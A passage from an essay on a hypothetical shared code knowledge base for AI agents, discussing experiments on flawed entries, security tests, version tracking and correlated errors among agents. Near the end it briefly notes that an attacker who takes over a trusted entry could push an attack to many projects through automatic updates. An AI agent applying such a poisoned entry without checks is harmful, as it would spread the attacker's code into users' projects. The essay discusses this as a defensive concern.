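A randomised experiment could test the prediction cheaply. All agents would receive the same task and the same flawed entry. One group would see a warning in a code comment, a second would see it in a reply, and a third would get no warning. Researchers would attack the resulting programs, then ask new agents to extend them without access to the original entry. If the reply prevented the flaw about as well as the comment did in both rounds, separating the warning from the code wouldn't matter. The reply would probably do fairly well in the first round, since forum discussions have helped a model repair its code, but much worse in the second.

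### What agents could do better than forum readers

All four predictions assume that agents will behave roughly as programmers did, but agents don't have to. Much of what went wrong on the forum happened because people were busy, bored or unaware, and software can repeat a dull check as often as someone is willing to pay for it.

Testing is the clearest example. An entry about secure connections could include a test like this one:

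```python
def test_rejects_forged_certificate():
    with pytest.raises(ssl.SSLError):
        connect("forged-cert.test")
```

The test connects to a server with a forged certificate and passes only if the program refuses the connection. Code that accepts every certificate would fail. Each agent that used the entry could run the test in its own project, and its report would then give some evidence of whether the code is secure. The file server study showed that a program can run such attacks thousands of times with little human help.

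The service's operator could also recheck every entry the same night that researchers discover a new weakness or a company releases a better model. On the forum, an answer recommending SHA-1 stayed up after SHA-1 became unsafe unless a volunteer happened to return to it. Most of the delay there came before anyone reported the flaw, so rechecking could remove the longest part of the delay.

Agents can also keep better records than people. Most copied forum code has no link to its source, but an agent could always note the number and version of the entry it copied from. These notes would make copied code easier to update, much as version numbers do for libraries. If version 4 of an entry fixed a flaw, a search for the entry's number would find the projects that still had version 3, and an agent could adapt the fix to each project and run its tests.

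Current models can find many of the flaws in their own code when asked, and some write safer code when reminded about security. A shared knowledge base could automate both prompts for every answer, so its users wouldn't have to remember them.

Diverse checks would help reduce correlated errors. An operator could require reports from models built by different companies, or give more weight to an agent that attacked the code than to one that only ran it. If this lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1, 20 reports would count as about seven independent reports instead of two.

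The difficulty is partly that running an attack takes more time and computing power than reporting that the error has gone, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Stack Overflow for Agents does award reputation for useful reports, which may be enough to encourage simple tests. Someone also has to define what the tests should look for. A shared test can't detect leaks of private information, for example, if nobody has specified what is private.

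Automatic updates can deliver a correct fix to every project within an hour, but they can deliver an attack just as quickly if an attacker takes over a trusted entry. The attack would reach projects without an agent having to look it up, as was necessary with Shmueli's false document. Requiring a person to approve each change would reduce the danger but bring back the delay, since maintainers often leave even finished repairs waiting.

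An operator could compare the two outlooks by attaching security tests and update notices to a random half of its new entries, waiting six months, and then attacking the projects that had used entries from each half. If the extra features worked, attacks should succeed noticeably less often against projects that used the entries with them.

Outsiders may find it hard to study how bad answers spread through Stack Overflow for Agents. Forum researchers could download every public post with its full edit history, under a licence that let them share the data. According to goncalovelosa, posts on Stack Overflow for Agents don't have a Creative Commons licence. The company also owns the records of which agents used which entries, so for now only the company can measure how far a bad answer has spread.
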